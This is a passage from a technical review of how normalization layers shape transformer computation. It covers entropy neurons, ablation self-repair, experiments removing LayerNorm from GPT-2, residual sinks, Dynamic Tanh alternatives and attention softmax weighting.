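where $q$ is the length of the added vector relative to the stream. A rival half as long as the stream would cost the correct token about 11% of its logit without opposing it in any way.

This dilution was at most a minor effect in Zhang and Lin's experiment, which tested three models on questions they answered correctly until a misleading context changed their answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the stream's old length to its new length was 0.978, so dilution would have reduced the correct token's logit by about 2%. In Qwen-3-4B and GLM-4-9B, the stream became slightly shorter, which would have raised the logit slightly. Yet the logit often fell from strongly positive to near zero or below. The angle between the added vector and the correct token's direction explained 90% of the variance in the size of this fall in Qwen and 87% in GLM.

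### At the output, confidence changes but the leader does not

At the final normalization, the difference between the logits of two tokens $a$ and $b$ is

$$z_a-z_b=\frac{(\gamma\odot(w_a-w_b))\cdot r}{s(r)}$$

The divisor is positive and the same for every token's logit, so the sign of the difference between two logits depends only on the numerator, which is a plain sum of contributions. A component that changes only the divisor scales all the gaps between logits by the same factor. Greedy decoding still picks the same token, but sampling draws it more or less often. So-called entropy neurons affect a model's confidence this way.

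The exception is when the model adds something after the division, because the divisor can then change which token has the higher logit. LayerNorm's bias, for example, adds a fixed amount to each token's logit that the divisor doesn't scale. Suppose the numerator is 4 higher for token $a$ than for token $b$, and the bias adds 1 more to $b$'s logit than to $a$'s. With a divisor of 2, $a$ leads by $4/2 - 1 = 1$, but with a divisor of 5 it trails by 0.2. A bias on the logits themselves would have the same effect. Llama has neither bias, so its divisor can't change the order.

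In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) found a case in which the final divisor is useful. They trained 45 tiny transformers, with 4,051 parameters each, on shuffled groups of three tokens. One token, the parent, had one of two values, and each of the other two, its children, matched that value with a fixed probability. When that probability is 80%, one child makes the matching parent value 80% likely, and a second child that agrees raises this to about 94%. In log-odds, which here are the difference between two logits, the second child doubles the evidence.

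Attention in these models roughly averages the two children, and an average of two agreeing clues is no stronger than one clue. Most of the added confidence came from the final LayerNorm. The parts of the embeddings that distinguish one variable from another partly cancel in the average, so the stream gets shorter, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, and the log-odds rise. For combinations withheld from training, the stream shrank only 67% as much, and the log-odds fell short of doubling. Mohammadpour and Franke don't expect the results to transfer directly to large models, but they show that a model can learn to use the common divisor.

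In larger models too, the final divisor seems to affect the size of an effect more than its sign. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports an effect that was positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama 3.2. Freezing the final divisor left both signs unchanged, but the test did not alter the normalization steps inside the network.

### Inside the network, later computation can change

Before an attention or MLP layer, a change of scale can alter more than the model's confidence. Suppose an MLP neuron receives 3 from the normalized stream, has a bias of $-2$, and uses an activation function that turns negative inputs into zero. Its activation is 1. If another component doubles the divisor, the neuron receives 1.5, its input after the bias is $-0.5$, and its activation is 0. Llama's MLP layers have no such biases, but the output of their activation function still isn't proportional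 to its input.

Attention is more sensitive to layer normalization than the output is, because each position in the text has its own divisor. Suppose a head gives two earlier positions scores of 4 and 2, so the first gets about 7.4 times the attention weight of the second. A component then increases the length of the residual stream vector at the first position, without adding anything that the head's key matrix picks up. If the divisor there doubles, the first score falls to 2 and the weights are equal. If it triples, the second position gets more weight than the first. A change in the divisor can't reverse the order of tokens at the output, because they all share the same one.

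Some models normalize queries and keys a second time, which would undo a pure change of scale. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) examines video-generating transformers of this kind, in which a few entries of the residual stream are extremely large. During normalization, a large entry raises the divisor at its position and shrinks all the other entries there. The attention weights can still change after the second normalization, presumably because the vector's direction changes along with its scale.

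*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) measured how such rescaling affects performance by setting a few large entries to zero at the inputs of certain attention layers. In one version the divisor shrank accordingly, which amplified the remaining entries, and in the other it stayed at its old value. The amplification lowered the average score on four tasks from 15.2% to 4.5% in a model with 340 million parameters, but raised it from 22.3% to 28.9% in a model with 1.3 billion. This difference can't be predicted from the formula for the divisor, because it depends on what later layers do with the rescaled input.

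The length of the stream also affects how strongly later layers respond to earlier ones, because adding the same vector to a longer stream changes the next layer's input less, as the derivative above shows. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the stream in Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly, and that the size of a layer's output relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the network.

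### How the divisor hides the effect of an ablation

If a component's output points in the same direction as the residual stream, removing it shortens the stream, and normalization then amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda identified this as a form of self-repair, in which the rest of the network makes up for part of the effect lost in an ablation. Their early study covered fairly small models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

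They first consider a head whose output goes straight to the final normalization. Write $S$ for the divisor before the ablation, $S'$ for the divisor after it, and $\Delta DE$ for the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor. The new logit is the old logit plus $\Delta DE$, all multiplied by $S/S'$. Subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

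The first term is the change from rescaling the original logit, and the second is the loss of the head's direct effect, also rescaled. Suppose the logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.20$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A change of only 2% in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's effect because it rescales the whole logit, and the head supplied only a small part of that logit. The gap between two tokens' logits behaves the same way, and Rushing and Nanda note that a ratio of 1.02 changes a gap of 10 by 0.2.

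To measure the ratio, they ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on a million tokens of The Pile, the text used to train the model. In this model the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after the head. They kept the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest and compared three kinds of ablation:

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which the divisor shrank |
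|---|---|
| Its output on unrelated text (resample ablation) | 90.66% |
| Its average output (mean ablation) | 98.75% |
| Zero (zero ablation) | 100% |

Their tentative explanation is that when a head strongly supports the correct token, its output usually points in a similar direction to the outputs of many other components, and so to the residual stream. The head's output on unrelated text probably doesn't point that way, so it fails to restore the length the stream lost. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token.

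Rushing and Nanda then studied heads throughout several models. They subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers from each head's total self-repair, and attributed the remainder to the final divisor. On average, across many layers, the divisor restored around 30% of a head's direct effect.

They warn that this figure is only a rough indication. It covers only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. Without these steps the averages became extreme, because many direct effects are close to zero and the repair is often larger than the effect. An appendix instead suggests that the divisor restores more than the head's entire direct effect in about 30% of cases. Elsewhere the paper describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a third quantity. The figure is good evidence that the divisor matters in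 ablations, but it isn't reliable enough to correct the result of a particular one.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that the models were repairing themselves intentionally. They came to see the part of this self-repair due to normalization as a side effect, because ablating a component changes the length of the residual stream, and normalization then divides the remaining contributions by a different number without any other component having to respond. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most, or freezing the divisor during the ablation.

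Newer studies find that rescaling explains little of what other components do after an ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened the neurons that carry a true-or-false verdict in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Other components that had opposed the verdict then began to support it, and rescaling explained at most 4.5% of this shift in the cases they checked. This figure measures changes in other components' effects, while the earlier 30% measures the share of a head's effect that the divisor restores, so the two aren't comparable. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the heads that normally copy a name are missing. Freezing normalization made the backup heads easier to identify, so rescaling can't be what makes them appear.

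### Whether normalization is zero-sum

Normalization scales every component's contribution by the same factor. When one component's output grows, whether that factor shrinks depends on the direction of the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) describes normalization as zero-sum, with all contributions shrinking in proportion when one component's output grows, but this is true only for some directions. To show this, the table adds a vector of length 3 to a stream of $(4,0)$ in three different directions and divides each sum by its length.

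| Added vector | Length of the sum | What $(4,0)$ becomes | What the added vector becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $(1,0)$ | |
| Aligned, $(3,0)$ | 7 | $(0.57,0)$ | $(0.43,0)$ |
| Orthogonal, $(0,3)$ | 5 | $(0.8,0)$ | $(0,0.6)$ |
| Opposed, $(-3,0)$ | 1 | $(4,0)$ | $(-3,0)$ |

In the aligned case, the claim is literally true because the two contributions add up to 1. In the orthogonal case, the original contribution loses 0.2 while the new one gains 0.6, so the loss and gain don't match, although the squares of the two contributions still add up to 1. In the opposed case, the original contribution becomes four times as large, and the new one also grows in magnitude.

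One quantity does have a fixed total. If we take the part of each output that points along the final stream and divide it by the stream's length, these shares always sum to one:

$$\sum_i\frac{c_i\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}=1$$

The shares in the three cases are 0.57 and 0.43, 0.64 and 0.36, and 4 and $-3$. Because a share can be negative, a fixed total doesn't limit how large the others can become. Enlarging a component slightly raises the divisor if the same product $c_i\cdot r$ is positive and lowers it if the product is negative.

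Two components can push a token's logit in opposite directions even when their output vectors don't point in opposite directions. In the small example, the head's $(3,2)$ and the MLP layer's $(-2,4)$ have opposite effects on one token's logit, but the vectors are slightly aligned, so the MLP layer raised the divisor and reduced the head's contribution.

In trained models, the outputs of different layers can oppose each other, be orthogonal, or align. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared layer outputs on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the outputs of neighboring layers opposed each other, with an average cosine of about $-0.2$ and values as low as $-0.4$. Outputs of layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or positively aligned. A cosine of $-0.2$ is too weak to reverse the growth of the divisor by itself. The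 sum of two equally long outputs at that angle is 1.26 times as long as either one, compared with 1.41 times if they are orthogonal.

A layer's effect on the divisor depends on how its output compares with the whole stream. An output a fifth as long as the stream shortens it if the cosine between them is below $-0.1$. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B this cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, largely negative through the rest of the first half, and positive in the second half. Some layers in the first half may therefore shorten the stream and amplify everything already in it, contrary to the zero-sum claim. The claim should hold better in the second half, where outputs tend to lengthen the stream.

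### Whether the common divisor creates competition

Normalization makes components interact even when they push in the same direction. Two orthogonal contributions reduce each other, and so do two that support the same token. A larger contribution from one component often reduces another's, but can increase it if their vectors are opposed. In the visual cortex model, by contrast, all the terms in the pooled activity are positive, so a larger input to one neuron can only reduce the responses of the others.

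At a given position, normalization divides every contribution by the same number. A component that increases this divisor therefore shrinks its own output by the same factor as the outputs that reinforce or oppose it, and the ratios between contributions don't change. The reduction can look selective when attention compares positions, because a component may increase the divisor at one position and not at another.

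Division alone doesn't exclude any contribution. Next to an orthogonal contribution of 4,000, a contribution of 3 shrinks to less than a thousandth, but it is still present and has the same sign. If it has no effect, the cause is a later step, such as a neuron whose input has fallen below its threshold.

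## Components that act through normalization, and models without it

Rushing and Nanda concluded that the self-repair due to normalization is a side effect of the division. Normalization makes models easier to train, but some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the shared divisor, which suggests that trained models also use it.

### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons are in the last MLP layer and are named after entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is confident. They have unusually large output weights, yet they barely change any token's logit relative to the others. Training usually penalizes large weights, so these weights should have shrunk if they did nothing. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what these neurons do.

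In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns the 768 entries of the residual stream into 50,257 logits. About a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on any logit, although a matrix of this shape could let every direction affect some logit. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these dozen directions. Their output increases the stream vector's length, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the gaps between logits shrink.

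Suppose an entropy neuron's output is at right angles to the rest of the stream and three quarters as long. Adding it makes the stream 1.25 times as long, so after normalization, a lead of 3 for token $a$ over token $b$ falls to 2.4, and the odds of $a$ over $b$ fall from about 20:1 to about 11:1. If $b$ led by 3 instead, its lead would also fall to 2.4, so the neuron would raise $z_a-z_b$ rather than lower it. This is a crossover interaction between the neuron and the components that determine which token leads. Direct logit attribution would assign the neuron an effect of zero in both cases.

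To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. They did this once with the divisor free to change, which gives the total effect, and once with the divisor held at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share of the effect that passes through the divisor is then

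$$1-\frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and the direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of it. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, although the size of the effects varied. In Llama 2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the model's entropy but rarely its top prediction.

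One neuron in GPT-2 Small shows why this could be useful. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also tested the neuron on 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. In the second copy, the model became much more confident and the neuron's activation changed substantially. Capping the activation at its average from the first copy lowered the entropy by up to 70%.

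Induction heads partly drive this neuron. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict what followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues made three of them attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level in the first copy. So the heads that make the model confident about repeated text also activate a neuron that limits this confidence.

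It is less clear how far this extends beyond repetition. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that the evidence on induction heads comes from exact copies and short repeated phrases, which leaves open what happens when a model has to weigh retrieved documents against what it learned in training. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons regulate copying from the prompt.

Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why models' confidence changes after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found mostly the same entropy neurons before and after this stage, with very similar weights. The comparison covered only weights, so the same neurons could still activate more or less strongly in the post-trained model.

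Entropy neurons show that models use the final divisor to regulate confidence, but models can also regulate it without the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues found another group, token frequency neurons, which add directly to the logits, raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is. This moves the prediction toward or away from the overall token frequencies.

### Taking LayerNorm out of a trained model

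Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the need directly by removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation at each position with a fixed number, the average over many tokens:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta$$

The divisor $\bar\sigma$ no longer depends on the stream, so one can fold the whole step into the neighbouring weights. Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models irreparably, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. They first replaced those before the MLP layers, then those before attention, and finally the last one. During fine-tuning, they also penalized variation across positions in the standard deviation of the stream before the unembedding.

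The table compares the results with those of control models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The losses are on held-out text from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for fine-tuning.

| GPT-2 model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
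| Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
| XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |

An increase in loss of 0.067 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 6.5% less probability, and an increase of 0.014 means about 1.4% less. These increases are small, but longer fine-tuning did not remove them. On a filtered version of The Pile, the models without LayerNorm had losses 0.025 to 0.096 higher than the original GPT-2 models.

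On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model's average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. The problem disappears when they filter out text with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. LayerNorm probably protects against such cases because it divides the residual vector by its length, so an unusually long vector can't enlarge the logits.

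Baroni and colleagues also measured how much the usual assumption of a fixed divisor distorts direct logit attribution. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the attribution with the exact change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the final LayerNorm. On 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the exact effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The error was 58% in the control model and 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

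The 0% is guaranteed, because a constant divisor makes the logit an exact sum. The 49% is more informative because it applies to an ordinary model. But it is an average over all heads, including many with small effects, so it doesn't mean that the attribution of each important head is wrong by half.

Attribution patching did not improve in models without normalization. This method estimates the effect of replacing an internal vector with its value on another prompt by multiplying the change in the vector by the gradient of the output. This takes much less computation than running the model again for every replacement. Normalization had seemed an obvious source of error because its derivative ignores any change in the direction of the existing residual stream vector.

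Baroni and colleagues tested the method on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name. Removing LayerNorm didn't improve the accuracy, which changed by −0.026 on average across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Other nonlinear steps must therefore cause most of the errors. The attention softmax and the MLP activation functions are the obvious candidates, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

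Baroni and colleagues identified the same three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Ablating them increased the loss in the original model, had a much weaker effect in the control, and had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The last result is expected, because when the divisor is constant, output in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero has almost no effect on the logits.

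The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues print the original value as 0.0019, but their confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 implies it was 0.019. They suspect the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this change, and that other components also work less well now that the size of their inputs varies.

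The paper's conclusion changed between versions. In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues wrote that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling." The ICLR 2026 version, titled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, calls LayerNorm "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in these models."

The second claim fits the evidence better. A model that breaks when all its normalization is removed at once depends on it, even if fine-tuning can teach the model to work without it. The fine-tuning also makes up for part of what normalization did. If every residual vector had the same length, dividing by a constant would give the same result as LayerNorm, and the penalty pushes the vectors toward equal lengths. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other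 positions. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500, even in runs that omitted the penalty.

### The final divisor and the ones inside

Entropy neurons act through the final normalization, while the other normalization steps affect what attention and MLP layers receive. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed the two kinds separately. Instead of replacing one step after another, they blended each normalization with a fixed scaling:

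$$g\,\frac{x}{s(x)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma$$

Here $s(x)$ is the usual divisor, $c$ is a constant that matches the two parts as closely as possible, and $\tilde\gamma$ is a second learned gain. A single number $g$ controls all the steps. It starts at 1, which gives ordinary normalization, and falls gradually to 0.

They first used this method while training small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Removing the internal normalization raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing the final normalization as well raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%.

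During training, the final normalization also prevents the length of the last residual vector from affecting the loss. Without it, the model can reduce its loss on any token it already predicts correctly by scaling up all its logits. If the correct token leads by 2, for example, doubling every logit makes it lead by 4. Training then keeps increasing the logits, which Kanavalau and colleagues call logit chasing. They largely prevented it with a penalty that holds the residual stream at a fixed length.

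They also fine-tuned the GPT-2 models and compared them with those of Baroni and colleagues. Removing the final LayerNorm in addition to the internal ones changed the loss on OpenWebText by between −0.005 and +0.017. In these fine-tuned models, everything that entropy neurons and other components can do through the final divisor therefore improves the average loss very little. The fully normalization-free XL model had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, so removing LayerNorm doesn't inevitably lead to the loss of 130 seen in the earlier model.

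*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an even smaller increase in loss for a model of GPT-2's scale that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can assign weights of exactly zero. Replacing all 25 normalization steps during fine-tuning on about 1.3 billion tokens raised the loss by 0.0087. A model trained from scratch with a substitute called BandNorm had a loss 0.11 higher than the fine-tuned model's, so removing normalization after training seems easier than training without it.

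### Large entries that shrink the rest

Larger models also appear to use the divisors inside the network. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found what they call residual sinks in two Qwen3 models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. Residual sinks are a few fixed entries of the residual stream that are much larger than the others at nearly every position.

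Like the large entries in video-generating transformers, a residual sink shrinks all the other entries during normalization. The sink itself would still dominate the normalized vector if the model didn't multiply it by a small learned gain. In one of the Qwen team's models, most gains were close to 1, while the gain on the residual sink fell as low as 0.004.

For example, a vector with 100 entries of 1 and one entry of 20 has a root mean square of about 2.2, so normalization reduces the ordinary entries from 1 to about 0.45 and the large one from 20 to about 9. A gain of 0.005 then reduces the large entry to 0.045. If the large entry grows from 20 to 40 before normalization, the ordinary entries fall to about 0.24, and the large one still contributes almost nothing.

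Entropy neurons work much like residual sinks. Both contribute little directly but have a large effect on everything else because they enlarge the normalization divisor. Entropy neurons do this by writing in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, and a residual sink does it through an entry that the gain suppresses before the next layer.

Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling and argue that it is essential for training. To test this, they trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and clipped the entries of the stream to a maximum size. They did this in a standard model and in one with gated attention, which multiplies the output of attention by a learned factor. The gate removes most of the extreme values linked to attention sinks, leaving mainly the residual sinks. The table also includes two alternatives to clipping, PreAffine and GatedNorm.

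| Model | Largest entry | Final loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 6,000 | 1.964 | |
| … clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| … clipped at 100 or 10 | | diverged | |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 | |
| … clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |
| … clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |
| … with PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | −0.003 |
| … with GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | −0.006 |

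Clipping was disastrous in the standard model but not in the gated one. Limiting entries to 10 when they would otherwise have reached 2,800 worsened the gated model's result by only 0.003, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that large entries are essential. The clipped model may have rescaled its inputs in another way, such as by using several moderately large entries. But the instability seems to come mainly from the extreme values linked to attention, as Qiu and colleagues conclude.

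PreAffine and GatedNorm give better evidence that rescaling is useful. PreAffine multiplies the stream by a learned vector before RMSNorm, so an entry can be large when the divisor is computed without being large in the stream. In one model, this vector reached 7.19 at an entry where the gain after normalization was 0.06. The large value had moved from the stream into the weights and still changed the divisor.

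GatedNorm multiplies each entry of the normalized stream by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the whole normalized stream. With GatedNorm, the residual sinks mostly disappeared. In a model with about 24 billion parameters, GatedNorm also raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8, while PreAffine raised it to 53.0.

GatedNorm adds a second, more selective way for the entries to interact, because the gate can shrink some entries and not others, whereas the common divisor scales them all by the same factor. A version with a single gate value for the whole vector reduced the residual sinks about as well but hardly improved performance. So models appear to benefit from input-dependent rescaling, and the common divisor may be a crude way to get it. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why such rescaling helps.

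### Training without a shared divisor

Researchers can also train a transformer from the start without letting one entry rescale another. The best-known method is Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Transformers without Normalization*. It applies an S-shaped function to each entry separately:

$$\text{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The learned number $\alpha$ is the same for every token and every entry. The output is nearly proportional to the input for small values and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones.

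Zhu and colleagues chose this function because they saw S-shaped curves when they plotted the outputs of LayerNorm against its inputs in trained models. At each position, LayerNorm only rescales the vector, so the points for that position lie on a straight line. But LayerNorm divides by a larger number at positions with extreme values, which makes their lines flatter, and the lines together form an S.

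The formula for RMSNorm also gives an S-shaped curve for a single entry. If the squares of all the other entries add up to a constant $C$, an entry $x$ becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,x}{\sqrt{x^2+C}}$$

which rises steeply near zero and levels off at $\sqrt d$. In DyT, nothing corresponds to a change in $C$. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm by removing the dependence between entries. It also finds that a function based on an inverse square root, like the one above, treats extreme values more as normalization does.

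Components can still interact in a DyT model if they write to the same entry. With $\alpha=1$, two components that each add 1 to an entry would produce about 0.76 individually and 0.96 together, so the interaction contrast is $0.96-0.76-0.76+0$, or about −0.56. Applying the inverse of tanh to that entry makes the contributions additive again, so this interaction is removable. DyT eliminates only the effect of one entry on another, which residual sinks depend on.

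How well DyT works varies greatly between studies. The losses in the table come from different data, so only the differences are comparable.

| Study | Model | Loss with normalization | Loss with DyT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 1.59 | 1.60 | +0.01 |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 70B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.00 |
| Chen, Lu and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million | 2.94 | 2.97 | +0.03 |
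| Byun and colleagues | Llama, 374 million | 3.216 | 3.299 | +0.083 |
| Byun and colleagues | Llama, 1 billion | 2.877 | 2.894 | +0.017 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2 billion | 1.964 | 2.216 | +0.252 |

The GPT-2 result is from *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), and the smaller Llama results are from *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Qiu and colleagues list their gap as 0.259, but they measure it against their model with gated attention.

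Part of the disagreement probably comes from the training settings. Zhu and colleagues found that the starting value of $\alpha$ matters little in most kinds of model but a lot in large language models. They tuned it for each size of LLaMA, separately for attention and the other layers, and added a learned scaling factor after the embedding. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a learning rate of 0.0043. Their DyT model diverged at that rate and converged only at 0.0005, the lowest they tried. If normalization allows a higher learning rate, comparing the models at settings that suit both could miss part of normalization's advantage.

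Theory also gives a reason to expect DyT to be more fragile. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) calculates that gradients in an untrained network grow much faster with depth when the network uses tanh-like functions than when it applies normalization before each layer. In experiments on small image models, a function of this kind did make training more sensitive to depth and to the initial weights.

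The missing rescaling also seems to matter. When Qiu and colleagues added gated attention to their DyT model, it trailed an equally gated RMSNorm model by only 0.084. With another gate after each DyT step, which lets entries affect each other again, the gap was 0.018.

Chen and colleagues improved on DyT by keeping the entries independent and searching for a better curve. Their choice, Derf, uses the error function, another S-shaped curve, and adds a learned shift. It matched LayerNorm's loss of 2.94 in GPT-2 and beat LayerNorm in image classification, with an accuracy of 82.8% against 82.3% for one model. But Derf had a higher loss on the training data than normalization in every model they tested. They conclude that Derf fits the training data less closely but generalizes better.

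Byun and colleagues instead restored the dependence between entries. Their function, BHyT, is

$$\text{BHyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,x}{\kappa\,s(x)}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are constants and $s(x)$ is again the root mean square of the stream. To save time, the model computes $s(x)$ exactly only once per layer and estimates it before the MLP. BHyT had a lower loss than both RMSNorm and DyT at each of the two sizes, at 3.207 for the smaller model and 2.802 for the larger. Byun and colleagues trained each model only once, so the small advantage over RMSNorm at 374 million parameters may not mean much. The advantage at 1 billion, 0.075, is larger than most of the differences in this literature.

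### Whether models need the interaction

The models of Baroni and colleagues end up with a linear replacement for normalization and still work, but linear replacements have failed in other experiments. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh from DyT in image models, leaving only a learned scaling, training diverged. Chen and colleagues also found that functions that grow too quickly, including a straight line, make training fail early.

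The models differ in when they lose normalization. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 after it had finished training. The TinyStories models of Kanavalau and colleagues are an intermediate case, because they had full normalization only during the first 5% of training and then gradually lost it. This suggests that training needs some control over extreme values at the start, and that a small model can later learn to keep its activations in range.

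That control can also come from limiting each entry separately, without a shared divisor. Derf and a well-tuned DyT do this and can match normalization, in DyT's case at up to 70 billion parameters. So training a language model doesn't strictly require interaction between entries at these steps. Interaction does seem to help, since the worst-performing DyT model recovered most of the difference once gates supplied rescaling, and BHyT did better with a shared divisor than DyT did without one.

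The evidence that trained models can work without normalization comes only from GPT-2 and smaller models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody in these studies removed normalization from a model with prominent residual sinks, such as Qwen3 or DeepSeek-V3. Removing it there could do more harm, because the model would need another way to rescale its inputs, and a very large entry with a tiny gain would no longer have any use.

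## How the attention softmax divides weight among positions

The softmax in an attention head produces positive weights that add up to one, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it. Normalization divides all contributions at a position by the same number, but it doesn't give them a fixed total to share.

### One head, step by step

Suppose a head can attend to three positions and its query is $(2,1)$. Without the constant that normally divides the dot products, a key of $(1,0)$ gives a score of 2, a key of $(0,1)$ gives 1, and a key of $(0,0)$ gives 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The table shows the resulting weights, and the weights after adding a fourth position with a score of 2.

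| Position | Key | Score | Weight among three | Weight among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,0)$ | 2 | 0.665 | 0.399 |
| 2 | $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0.245 | 0.147 |
| 3 | $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 4 | $(0,2)$ | 2 | | 0.399 |

The fourth position adds 7.39 to the total, so the first three weights each shrink to 60% of their earlier values. The ratios between them don't change.

The head then averages the value vectors with these weights. Suppose the first three positions would add 1, 0 and 2 to a token's logit if each had all the weight. With only these three positions in the softmax, the head adds $0.665\times1+0.245\times0+0.090\times2$, or about 0.85. This average stays between 0 and 2 whatever the scores are, whereas a sum of component outputs has no such limits.

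*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the general rule for prefix tuning, which adapts a model by training extra vectors that attention treats as positions. If the prefix takes a share $\lambda$ of the weight, every other weight is multiplied by $1-\lambda$, and the head's output moves $\lambda$ of the way from its old value toward the average of the prefix's values. This holds only within one layer, because a prefix in a lower layer also changes the queries, keys and values in the layers above.

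### What one score does to the output

Position $j$ has score $b_j$ and weight $a_j$, and the head would add $u_j$ to the chosen logit if position $j$ had all the weight. If the final normalization divisor stays fixed, the head's direct contribution to the logit is $y=\sum_j a_ju_j$.

A small increase in $b_j$ raises the exponential of that score and also the total that divides all of them. The weights change at the rates

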